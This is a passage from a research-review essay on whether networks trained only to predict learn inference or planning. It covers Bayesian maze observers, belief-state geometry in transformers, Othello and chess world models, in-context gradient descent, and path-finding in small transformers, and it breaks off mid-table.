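The long route in the maze might pass a newspaper kiosk. The observer thinks there is a 1% chance that visiting the kiosk is worth 4 to the walker and a 99% chance that it is worth nothing. A walker who likes the kiosk gets −3 from the short route and −5 + 4 = −1 from the long one, so takes the long route with probability 0.88. An indifferent walker takes it with probability 0.12. Seeing one trip by the long route raises the observer's estimate of the chance that the walker likes the kiosk from 1% to 7%. After nine long trips and one short one, the odds that the walker likes the kiosk are about 90,000 to 1, and the observer forecasts the long route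 with probability 0.88.

This is almost the same forecast as the counting observer's 0.9, but the two respond differently if builders lengthen the long route from five steps to nine. The kiosk is then no longer worth the trip. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, had already presented prediction under changed conditions as a use for this kind of model. The probability of the long route in each case is:

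| System | Long route takes 5 steps | Long route takes 9 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Observer who counts past trips | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Observer who plans for the walker | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Planner who cares only about steps | 0.12 | 0.002 |

People's forecasts resemble those of the observer who plans. In one of the 2009 experiments, 16 people watched animated walkers in mazes and judged where they were heading. If a walker went around a wall instead of through a gap in it, people thought it less likely that the walker wanted the goal the gap led to. They seemed to consider a route the walker could have taken but didn't.

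In another experiment, 23 people saw up to four trips by the same walker and then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. When the earlier trips had all made a detour through the same place, people expected the detour again. A model that allowed for a stop along the way correlated with their judgements at 0.97. A model that gave the walker only a final destination always predicted the direct route, and its correlation was −0.03. These results are good evidence that people attribute goals to walkers and use them to forecast. They don't show what steps people follow to do this, and someone could have learned to recognise the pattern of a deliberate detour without planning.

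The distinction between inference and planning is hard to apply to an observer that plans for the walker. The observer meets the definition of learned planning because it compares routes by where they lead and bases its forecast on the result. But it compares them using a goal it inferred from the walker's records. If we replace those records with those of a walker who avoids the kiosk, the observer will plan for that walker's goal instead. A planner whose own goal was to get a newspaper would keep going to the kiosk whatever it learned about other people.

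This difference doesn't always show in behaviour. If a program moves a robot by following the observer's forecasts, the robot will go to the kiosk too.

### What is left of the five tests

Showing that a future step can be read from a model's internals and affects its predictions is not enough to show planning. In the maze, both observers could represent the walker's next turn and use it in their forecasts.

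Working back from the end is weaker evidence of planning than it first appeared, because an observer can do it without choosing anything. If the observer learns that the walker came out of the maze with a newspaper, they will infer that the walker took the long route. Without the newspaper, the short route becomes more likely. The end has changed the inferred step before it, as the test requires. The test can still show that a network connects earlier steps to later ones, but it can't show that the network is selecting for the end, which planning requires.

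Comparing alternatives still works as a criterion for planning, provided that it doesn't require the network to examine routes one at a time. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen, Doohan and colleagues, 2026) describes a network designed to plan by inference. Separate groups of its neurons represent where the agent will be after one move, two moves and so on. Neurons excite each other if their locations can belong to the same route, and neurons for different locations at the same moment inhibit each other. Activity begins spread over many possible futures, then settles on one route. With a shorter and a longer path to the goal, the network reliably settled on the shorter one, unless the researchers started it close to the longer one. The routes compete without a sequential search, and the rewards along them influence which one wins.

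Training can also produce this mechanism. Jensen and colleagues trained recurrent networks to output the best next action in a maze where the reward at each location changed from moment to moment. Their learned connections closely followed the layout of the maze, with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.72 for other layouts. When two routes were close in value, a strong enough push towards one location on the worse route made a network represent that whole route. Networks trained on easier tasks, with a single fixed or moving goal, didn't reliably represent the future in this way. So a network can still compare alternatives when we describe its computation as inference, and we have to check each network to see whether it does.

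The coin toss suggests a further check for situations that involve chance. After choosing the gamble, a network that conditions naively on success should represent the coin as likely to land heads, while one that weighs the gamble properly should keep heads at 50%, even if heads leads to a much better outcome. Keeping heads at 50% would be evidence that the network predicts the consequences of an action separately from how much it values them.

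Having a separate standard of choice also remains a test, and it distinguishes a planner from an observer who plans for someone else. However, being able to change a network's goal isn't enough to show planning. In *Neuro-Inspired Inverse Learning for Planning and Control*, Kapitonova and Ball (2026) trained a network that receives a maze position and a goal and outputs 128 actions in one forward pass. They trained it to produce actions that score well in a learned model of the maze, so its computation is amortised, and a new goal can produce a new route without any search. Jensen and colleagues' designed network also gets its rewards from outside, and its plan disappears when the researchers remove them, so the standard it uses to compare routes isn't a lasting property of the network.

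To find out whose standard a network is using, researchers can change the evidence about the walker while keeping the maze the same. If the preferred route changes with the evidence, the network has probably inferred the walker's standard. If the preference stays the same across walkers who want very different things, the standard may be the network's own. But a fixed preference could also be a failure of inference, because a network trained only on walkers who like the kiosk might never have learned to use evidence about other walkers.

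## Sequence models that track hidden states

The observer in the maze planned on the walker's behalf to forecast a route. Other sequences involve nobody making choices, and are hard to forecast simply because they depend on a hidden state that changes over time. A network that learns to predict them has to estimate that state from indirect evidence but has no courses of action to compare, so these are the clearest cases of learned inference without learned planning.

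### A forecast worked by hand

Suppose the weather in a distant town is either wet or dry, and stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.9. An observer never sees the weather but gets a daily report that is correct with probability 0.8. The observer starts by giving wet weather a probability of 0.5. If the first report is "wet", Bayes' rule raises this to

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80.

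The weather may change overnight, so the forecast for the next day is less confident:

0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74.

A second wet report would then raise the probability to 0.92, and a dry one would lower it to 0.42. The newer report counts for more because the weather can change between reports. If it never changed, a wet report and a dry one would cancel out and leave 0.5. Over a long run of wet reports, the probability levels off at about 0.96, because the weather might have changed during the last night.

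The probabilities 0.74 and 0.26 are the observer's belief state. Any two sequences of past reports that lead to the same belief state justify the same forecast for every later day. A process of this kind, with a hidden state that changes at random and produces visible signals, is a hidden Markov model.

### Belief states inside a transformer

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states in small transformers. Their main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three letters. At each step, the state stays the same with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two. The process then emits the current state's letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. The transformer had four layers and took up to ten letters as input. It was trained only to predict the next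 letter, for a million steps on fresh sequences, and its training data did not include the hidden states.

An ideal observer of such a process updates its belief state by the rule

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**).

Here η is the list of current probabilities. The table T(x) gives the probability of emitting signal x and moving from each state to each possible next state, and **1** is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. For a wet report in the weather example, the table has 0.72 for staying wet, 0.08 for wet to dry, 0.02 for dry to wet and 0.18 for staying dry. Starting from 0.5 and 0.5, the numerator is 0.37 and 0.13, which gives 0.74 and 0.26 again.

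With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new letter maps the triangle to a smaller, distorted copy near one corner, and repeating this with further letters produces a fractal. A network that tracked only the latest letter would produce three points instead.

Shai and colleagues looked for the fractal by fitting a linear map, b ≈ Wa + c, from the activation a for every possible input to the ideal observer's belief state b. A two-dimensional slice of the 64-dimensional final activations closely reproduced the fractal. The pattern appeared gradually over training, and it remained when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression couldn't produce the fractal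 from just any activations.

The fractal might only reflect the network's forecasts for the next letter, though, because every belief state in Mess3 goes with a different forecast. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows that the first random bit comes next and an observer who knows that the second comes next both assign equal probability to 0 and 1. But after seeing that bit, only the second observer can predict the following one with certainty.

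The network represented such cases differently. Distances between its representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit forecasts. The belief states could be read from the combined activations of all the layers, but not from any single layer, including the final one, which only has to produce the next-bit forecast.

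Training on the next token can favour this extra information because it may help predict later tokens even when it doesn't affect the next one. The argument is strongest for recurrent networks, which lose whatever their internal state doesn't keep. A transformer has access to the earlier tokens, so it could in principle work out each prediction from scratch. Shai and colleagues also mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the random-bit task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Their result is therefore a finding about what training produces, since good prediction alone doesn't guarantee a linear representation.

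### How attention computes the update

Exact updating goes one step at a time, because each belief state depends on the one before. Attention handles all positions at once, so a single layer can't pass a belief state along from letter to letter. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a one-layer transformer does instead. Its attention head starts from the long-run probability of each state and adds a separate correction for each letter seen:

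P(state) + sum over letters of [P(state | that letter alone) − P(state)].

In the weather example, a wet report today adds 0.30 to the probability of wet weather, and one from yesterday adds 0.24. After a wet report and then a dry one, the sum is 0.5 + 0.24 − 0.30 = 0.44, close to the exact 0.42. After two wet reports it is 1.04, which is too high for a probability. Each correction is calculated independently of the other report, so the sum overshoots when the reports agree. In the transformer, the MLP after the attention head fixes this by stretching and compressing the sums to match the true belief states.

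Each correction shrinks with age at a rate that depends on how persistent the state is. In the weather example, it is multiplied by 0.8 each day. The attention weights in the trained networks closely followed the rate predicted for the process each network was trained on. The theory also predicts that a single attention head will fail when the state usually changes at each step. Yesterday's wet report is then evidence of dry weather today, so the corrections have to alternate between positive and negative, but attention weights can't be negative. Networks with one head did predict these processes worse, and a second head pushing in the opposite direction solved the problem. The networks matched the theory best when the letters were fairly unreliable signs of the state, and the letters in the original Mess3 experiment were more reliable than that.

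In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) tested how general the learned procedure is. They gave a larger transformer a new five-state process in every sequence, with that process's probabilities written at the start, so the network could not rely on memorised answers. Over 20 observations, the length used in training, the uncertainty in the network's forecasts differed from the exact value by an average of 0.000075 bits. Over 50 observations, the error was still small at 0.029 bits, but nearly 400 times larger. The network had learned a procedure that carries over to longer sequences, but only approximately. Probes suggested that the MLPs did most of the arithmetic, while attention mostly moved information to where the MLPs used it.

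Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, withheld some cases from training. Their networks, which had 4,051 parameters, were trained on groups of three tokens, made up of a cause and two clues to it. If each clue is right with probability 0.8, one clue gives odds of 4 to 1 and two that agree give 16 to 1. The networks learned to combine clues in some vocabularies, but in another they were never trained to predict the cause from both clues. On these withheld cases they still did far better than a random baseline, although their error was about ten times their overall error. This is hard to explain if they had only memorised an answer for each combination of tokens.

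Longer training doesn't always bring a network closer to exact inference. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) repeated the Mess3 experiment and continued one run for 100 times as many steps. The readout of belief states improved for tens of millions of steps, then got slightly worse and began to level off. A finite transformer can't express the exact calculation, so the network may have been settling on a nearby approximation.

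Some networks may use a simpler approximation. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on a single three-state process and found that it behaved almost exactly like a linear formula applied to the last eight observations. This is more compatible with Piotrowski and colleagues' account than it may seem, because a sum of separate corrections is also a linear formula. But it means we can't tell from good forecasts alone whether a network has a full belief state or a rule about recent observations.

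### Belief states in language models

Large language models can do something similar for processes they first encounter in a prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. The language models had to infer both how each process worked and its current state. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and process. For two of the four families of processes, the activations predicted the belief states better than the true next-letter probabilities did.

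The researchers also replaced the belief state at the last ten positions with one from a different sequence. The models' forecasts then matched the inserted belief state, while inserting a random one had no such effect. This passes the causal-use test for the next letter. Nobody has yet shown that the extra information, which matters only for later letters, affects later forecasts in these models.

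Dai and colleagues compared 12 language models with several standard prediction algorithms, and no single algorithm matched the models across all processes and prompt lengths. They also found that a probe could read information in early layers that later layers bypassed. Tracking seems less exact in more natural text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports that a model trained on text with a planted hidden variable had a noisier version of the ideal observer's belief state.

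A network can also track several interacting parties separately. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, trained transformers on data from two simple random machines, each taking the other's output as input. The beliefs about each machine occupied separate parts of the residual stream. Replacing the belief about one machine moved the forecast about 98% of the way to the ideal observer's new forecast, though this did not work for every process they tried. The researchers call the machines agents, but they have no goals and compare no actions. The researchers also prove that any process with two streams of signals can be described as two such agents interacting. So finding two "agents" inside a network doesn't show that planning produced the data, let alone that the network plans.

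### A board inferred from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so the legal moves depend on the colour of every disc in play. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from randomly generated games. The lists name the squares played but don't show the board. Because the moves were random, the network had no strategy to learn and only had to predict which moves were legal.

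Shai and colleagues point out that the board plays the role of the belief state in such a game. The moves so far determine the board exactly, so an ideal observer is certain of it, and the board determines which moves can follow. Li and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to classify the square as black, white or empty. Small neural networks worked well as probes, but linear probes did poorly.

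Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT encodes discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and that linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" succeed. Earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect disc colour. Black is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no fixed direction represents it.

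Both groups also changed the network's activations to represent a disc as the other colour, and the network then predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board. This is good evidence that the network uses its representation of the board to make predictions, but it isn't evidence of planning, because the network could work out the current board and its legal moves without representing what would happen after any move.

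Later researchers extended the result. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) supports it in tests on seven families of language models. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer version of Othello-GPT. A single layer can't replay a game move by move, so the information the probe reads must come from some kind of shortcut.

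### Whole boards or local rules

A readable board may therefore come from many local rules. One rule might be that if a player has just moved to a certain square and the opponent holds the next two, those two discs have probably changed colour. Hundreds of such rules could get most squares right without forming a general procedure for updating the board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis by jylin04 and colleagues, which concluded that a GPT trained on Othello relies on such a "bag of heuristics" and lacks a coherent world model.

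Vafa and colleagues tested for a world model by examining how networks learn new tasks. They gave every possible Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few labelled games, and checked how it labelled other games. If the network relies on the board position, it should give the same label to two move lists that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not improved either score.

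All the networks the researchers tested tended to confuse boards that had the same legal moves. When they trained one type of network to output the whole board, it often produced a board with some discs wrong but the correct set of legal moves. An ideal predictor would distinguish such boards, because their legal moves can differ later in the game.

A similar gap appears in physics. A transformer predicted the positions of orbiting planets with an R² above 0.9999, but after it was further trained to predict gravitational force, its answers implied a different and nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems.

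These results don't contradict the editing experiments. Changing a disc in Othello-GPT's internal board tests what the network uses to predict moves, while random labels test what a network relies on when it has to learn something new from little data. A network could use its board representation to predict moves but ignore it when learning the new task. But the results count against the stronger claim that predicting legal moves teaches a network a general model of the game. This matters for planning because comparing moves by where they lead requires a model that stays accurate after moves that haven't been made yet. Local rules that are good enough for the current turn might fail in those later positions.

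### Inferring how good the players are

A model trained on real games can also infer how strong the players are. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) trained a language model to predict the next character in transcripts of real chess games. Linear probes could read the board from the model's activations, and editing this internal representation of the board changed the model's play. The activations also contained an estimate of the players' skill, which the model had to work out from the moves.

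Karvonen then found a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to skill and added it during play, which raised the model's win rate by a factor of up to 2.6. The weights didn't change, so the model already had the means to play better, and adding the direction led it to imitate stronger players. Here, inference alone made the policy more capable.

The model might produce the better moves by recognising more patterns or by looking further ahead, much as the observer in the maze planned for the walker. Human experts plan further ahead than beginners, so a model could have a use for look-ahead when imitating experts that it doesn't have when imitating beginners.

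### Whether a stronger player brings more look-ahead

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) tested how a skill setting changes the computation in Maia-3, which predicts human moves from the board and the players' ratings. Litman raised the rating from 700 to 2500 Elo in steps of 100 while keeping the model's weights fixed. At each step, he removed each of the 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much the score of one particular move changed. He then averaged the heads' layer numbers, counting each head in proportion to its effect.

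For example, if a head in layer 2 and a head in layer 6 each change the score by 0.5, the average depth is 4. If the deeper head's effect grows to 1.5, the average rises to 5, even though the shallower head's effect is unchanged.

A similar shift occurred for forks, moves that attack the king and queen at once. The average moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks, out of eight layers. It rose at each of the 18 steps. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount throughout, but two deeper heads had four to eight times as much effect on knight forks at the highest rating as at the lowest. One of these two heads attends along the pattern of a knight's move. In a second measurement, which used the logit lens and removed nothing, the score for the fork also settled in later layers at higher ratings.

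Litman notes a parallel with human planning depth, but the depth he measured is a position in the stack of layers, and a later layer needn't represent a later move. This result therefore doesn't show that the network thinks further ahead when it imitates a stronger player, and his other measurements fit poorly with that interpretation. Quiet moves, which attack and capture nothing, also shifted deeper. So did blunders that leave a piece free to take, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even though the network gave them less probability as the rating rose.

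Chess puzzles allow a more direct comparison, because some need more look-ahead than others. Litman measured how much further the solution shifted than the best other move in the same position. The extra shift was 0.15 layers for checkmates in one move, 0.10 for checkmates in two and 0.12 for checkmates in three. The longer checkmates should have had a larger extra shift than checkmates in one move if the deeper layers were mainly there to look further ahead, but they did not. The kind of move mattered more than the length of the solution, with knight forks at 0.51, well above every puzzle type.

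The network also receives the rating as a number, so the experiment doesn't test whether it can infer the rating. The experiment shows that a skill setting can change which parts of a fixed network matter for a move, and that the heads it activates are at least partly specialised for particular pieces. These heads could be recognising patterns that weaker players miss.

Testing look-ahead directly would require changing the model's information about a later move. Researchers could apply the patching method that Jenner and colleagues used on Leela to Maia-3 at each rating, using only positions where it prefers the same move at every rating. If corrupting the information about the later move impaired the model's choice of the current move more at 2500 than at 700, the model would be using more look-ahead at the higher rating. The same test on Karvonen's model, with transcripts of strong and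 weak play in place of ratings, would cover the case where the network has to infer the players' skill.

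## Small transformers that fit lines and find paths

Nobody has traced human-imitating chess models closely enough to tell look-ahead from pattern recognition, but smaller networks with simpler tasks are easier to study. Researchers have worked out in some detail how one kind of transformer fits a line through points and how another finds a path through a tree. Both were trained only to predict, but the first adjusts an explanation of its data and the second works out a route.

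### Gradient descent inside an attention layer

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without changing their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) studied a simple case in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Each prompt contains pairs (x, y) that follow one linear rule, then a new x, and the network has to predict the matching y. The rule is different in every prompt, so the network can't memorise it.

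A standard way to fit such a rule is gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks. For the rule y = wx and N examples, one step changes the slope w by

Δw = −(η/N) × sum of (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢ,

where η is the learning rate. Suppose that the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the slope starts at 0 and η is 0.1. The errors are −2 and −4, and multiplying each by its x gives −2 and −8. The new slope is therefore 0.1/2 × 10 = 0.5, and the forecast at x = 3 is 1.5. The true rule, y = 2x, gives 6, so this step has gone a quarter of the way. A second step would raise the slope to 0.875. A learning rate of 0.4 would have reached the right slope at once.

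An attention head can produce the same forecast without ever writing down a slope. It normally scores how well the current position matches each other position, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted sum. Linear attention skips the middle step and uses the raw scores. If the score is the product of the two x values and each example contributes its y, the head computes

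(0.1/2) × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 0.05 × 30 = 1.5.

Von Oswald and colleagues prove that a single linear attention head can carry out such a step for any number of inputs and outputs. Each further layer can add another step.

### How closely the trained weights match

The proof shows only that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, the researchers trained a one-layer network on prompts with ten examples, each with ten input numbers. They then compared it with the constructed layer on 10,000 new tasks. The two made nearly the same predictions and responded almost identically to small changes in the test input.

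Different algorithms can give similar answers, so the researchers also compared the trained weights with those of the construction. The two sets matched after a correction for scale, and a network with their average did just as well as either. Both networks also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. When the researchers applied the trained layer repeatedly, with each update scaled down, its error fell just as it does under repeated gradient descent. Together, these results are about the strongest evidence one could expect that a single linear layer has learned a particular algorithm.

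The match is looser for more realistic networks. Networks with several layers beat plain gradient descent and were better described by a variant of it that also transforms the inputs at each step. Networks with ordinary attention matched the construction less closely. When x and y were separate tokens, a two-layer network did only as well as one step of gradient descent, apparently because it used its first layer to copy each pair together.

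*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to next-token prediction. Each training sequence came from a system whose state changed by its own randomly chosen linear rule, and the network had to predict the next observation. One linear layer again learned a nearly exact gradient step. In seven-layer transformers with ordinary attention, the error fell with sequence length almost exactly as it would after seven steps of an improved version of the algorithm. Probes also predicted the next observation more accurately from deeper layers. But matching error curves and successful probes are weaker evidence than matching weights, since another algorithm could produce both.

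### The Bayesian account and doubts about language models

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, had already proposed a different account. Long documents tend to be coherent, so a model that predicts them well has to infer the hidden concept behind each one. When a prompt contains several examples of a task, the model infers the concept they share in the same way. Xie and colleagues tested this on a small synthetic dataset, where both transformers and LSTMs, an older recurrent design, learned in context. Standard LSTMs have no attention heads, so in-context learning doesn't always depend on the attention sum above.

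The two accounts are compatible because one is about which answer the network reaches and the other is about the steps it takes. Suppose an observer, before seeing the two points, expects a slope near 0, with a variance of 1, and noise in each y, also with a variance of 1. The most probable slope is then 10/(5 + 1) = 1.67, which gives a forecast of 5 at x = 3. Gradient descent reaches the same slope if it minimises the squared error plus a penalty for large slopes and runs long enough. The 2023 work therefore describes its learned algorithm as a form of Bayesian inference. A single small step gives a forecast of 1.5, far below the Bayesian forecast of 5.

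It is much less clear that large language models do either of these things. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the regression networks were trained on exactly the task the researchers later tested, whereas language models learn from ordinary text. They also point out that a gradient step computed from all the examples together doesn't depend on their order, but reordering eight examples changed Llama-7B's output.

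This is good evidence against an exact match with ordinary gradient descent, and it also counts against an ideal Bayesian who treats the order of the data as irrelevant. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites further evidence against the Bayesian account. When order carries no information, a Bayesian's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make after seeing more data, and language models violate this condition.

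Shen and colleagues also object that the constructed key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros at Llama's size, while the real ones have a far smaller share. This objection is weaker, because a network could do the same calculation with its activations expressed along different directions, and its matrices would then have few zeros.

### Why the researchers call it mesa-optimization

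Von Oswald and colleagues use the term mesa-optimizer because training produced the algorithm. In a workshop abstract, they divide the process into two steps: the network constructs an internal objective, here the squared error on the examples seen so far, and then optimizes it. They present the result as a toy model of the process that Hubinger and colleagues described.

The one-layer network fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition only loosely, since it takes a single step and never computes how well any slope scores. Deeper networks, which keep improving their answer, fit it better. This doesn't make either kind of network an agent, because each adjusts a description of its data. A better slope gives a better forecast, but the network doesn't compute what would happen as a result of making that forecast. It can't lower the error by changing the data, and nothing in these experiments suggests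 that it represents that possibility.

The learned objective can still be wrong for a new task. When von Oswald and colleagues gave the sequence-trained networks ordinary regression examples, the forecasts improved with more examples but were worse than they could have been. The networks' first layer pairs every token with the next one, which makes sense for a sequence of states. In a list of examples, it also pairs each answer with the next, unrelated question, and the network fits these false pairs along with the real ones. Adding a trained separator token after each example made the forecasts much better.

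### Climbing a tree from the goal

Finding a path looks more like planning, because each output is a step towards a given goal. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer on binary trees with 16 nodes. The input lists the tree's edges, a goal at the end of a branch, and the root. The network outputs the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it produced the full path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

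Suppose that node 1 leads to nodes 2 and 3, node 2 leads to 4 and 5, and the goal is 5. The network has to choose between 2 and 3, and it does so by starting at the goal:

1. In the first layer, the attention head copies the start of every edge to the position of its end, so the position for node 5 now also contains node 2. It also copies the goal to the position where the network will make its prediction.
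2. The second layer finds the edge that ends at 5 and copies its start, node 2.
3. The third layer finds the edge that ends at 2 and copies node 1. This is where the path currently stands, so the next node must be 2.

Each layer after the first can climb one edge, so a six-layer network can climb at most five. Brinkmann and colleagues checked this with causal scrubbing, a form of patching that tests a specific claim about what an activation represents. If the fourth layer's head only writes the node three edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node in that position. When the researchers swapped outputs this way, the network kept almost all of its performance on paths of up to five edges.

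For longer paths, the network climbs from several nodes at once. It stores partial paths that start from other nodes at token positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas. If one position has traced the goal back to node B, and another has traced B back to node A, a later layer can join the two. When the researchers replaced the stored partial paths with those from another tree, the change had no effect on paths of up to four edges, little effect at five, and a significant effect on longer ones.

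The last two layers add a cruder rule that raises the scores of the current node's children unless they are dead ends. This is often a good guess when the goal is too far away to trace.

### Why an easier task can be harder to learn

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a task that looks easier. In a path-star graph, several arms of equal length extend from a central node. The network receives the edges in random order, along with the centre and the end of one arm, and has to output that arm from the centre outwards. Only the first step involves a choice, and the network could get it right by tracing the arm back from its end. Transformers and Mamba, a recurrent architecture, fitted up to 200,000 training examples perfectly, but on new graphs they chose the correct arm only about as often as chance (20% with five arms).

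Bachmann and Nagarajan blame teacher forcing, the standard practice of giving a network the correct earlier tokens while it learns to predict each next one. Once the network has the first node of an arm, it can find each later node by looking up a single edge. To test whether the networks had learned this shortcut, the researchers gave them a random first node. The networks followed the arm from that node nearly every time, even when it led away from the goal.

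The shortcut handles all the later nodes, so the network can learn to trace the whole arm only from predicting the first node. It gets no training signal for a partly correct trace. If each of five steps had ten possible operations, for example, the network would have to find the one correct combination among 100,000.

Two changes to training support this explanation. When the networks had to output the path from the goal back to the centre, so that every step was a simple lookup, even those trained from scratch solved the task. The second change replaced the correct earlier nodes with dummy tokens, so the networks could not use the shortcut. Most then failed even to fit the training data, but some learned the easier graphs, and one whose progress the researchers tracked learned the nodes nearest the goal first.

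*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) found that the choice of training graphs matters too. Its networks had to predict the next node on a path through a more general graph, which could contain several routes. In randomly generated graphs, the goal was usually only a step or two away, and networks trained on them did badly when it was further. A six-layer network trained on graphs that covered all distances equally became almost perfect. A network trained on searches of up to 12 steps could also handle 13 and 14 steps, but no more.

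This network's algorithm can extend its search by more than one edge per layer. Each node's position stores a set of nodes reachable from that node, and each layer merges sets that overlap. If node 1 can reach node 3, and node 3 can reach node 5, the network adds node 5 to node 1's set. The search distance can double with each layer, so six layers could in principle cover dozens of steps.

As graphs grew, however, the share of training runs that succeeded fell almost to zero, and neither bigger networks nor written intermediate steps fixed this. Saparov and colleagues concluded that standard training would not make future transformers solve the search task. This was a long extrapolation, since some of their networks represented each token with only 16 numbers. The researchers allowed that much larger models might behave differently.

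### What has changed since

The path-star failure now looks much less fundamental. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) shows that ordinary next-token training can succeed with small changes, such as hiding or replacing some of the correct earlier nodes at random. If the first node of an arm is hidden, the network can't use it to look up the second, so it has to trace back from the goal. This trace is a shorter version of the one needed to find the first node, so the network can learn the procedure in parts. Learning still gets harder as the arms become longer and more numerous.

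Frydenlund uses the same idea to explain why Saparov and colleagues' networks succeeded, and it would also explain Brinkmann and colleagues' result. A path through a tree can branch one edge from the goal, two edges from it, and so on, so the network can learn from easy choices before hard ones.

Theory also suggests why training sometimes produces a crude rule instead. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can tell which nodes are connected in graphs up to 3^L steps across. It learns to do this only if most of its training graphs are within that limit. Training on larger graphs favours a rule based on how many edges each node has. The dead-end rule in Brinkmann and colleagues' network is similar, and matters most when the goal is out of range.

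Other researchers have changed what the network has to predict. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, report that training a network to predict several tokens at once consistently beats next-token training on path-finding. They also prove that this training leads a simplified two-layer transformer to trace back from the goal. But multi-token prediction doesn't always work. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), it failed on graphs with five arms of length five, while training the network to predict the order of upcoming tokens gave perfect accuracy. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports close to 100% accuracy on every path-star graph tested, using networks that learn to predict their own next internal state.

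*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, March 2026) introduced latent look-ahead training. Before the network outputs a token, it feeds its final activations back in as extra input several times. The first of these extra positions is trained to predict the next token, the second to predict the one after, and so on. The positions can all attend to one another, so a prediction about a later token can change the prediction for the next one. The table compares two-layer networks trained this way with two alternatives, one of which has the same number of extra positions but no look-ahead training.

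| Task | Next-token training | Extra positions only | Latent look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9 × 9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| Which of two nodes the start leads to | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

Depth alone doesn't explain the gains, because an ordinary 32-layer network reached only 80% on the small Sudoku. The improvement on mazes, about six of the 200 test mazes, is too small to mean much. When the researchers added the method to existing language models with up to a billion parameters, the results were mixed and roughly equal to normal training.

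Better Sudoku scores are also poor evidence of planning. Suppose a cell could hold 1 or 3, and another cell in its row, filled in later, has to be 3. The first cell must then be 1. This is look-ahead, because it uses information about a later output to settle an earlier one. But the given numbers already determine the hidden digits, so the network can infer them without choosing between courses of action.

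### The five tests on lines and paths

The line-fitting and tree-climbing networks both run an identifiable algorithm with several steps, but they do differently on the five tests:

| Test | Fitting a line | Climbing a tree |
|---|---|---|
| Readable future | No later action to read | Passes |
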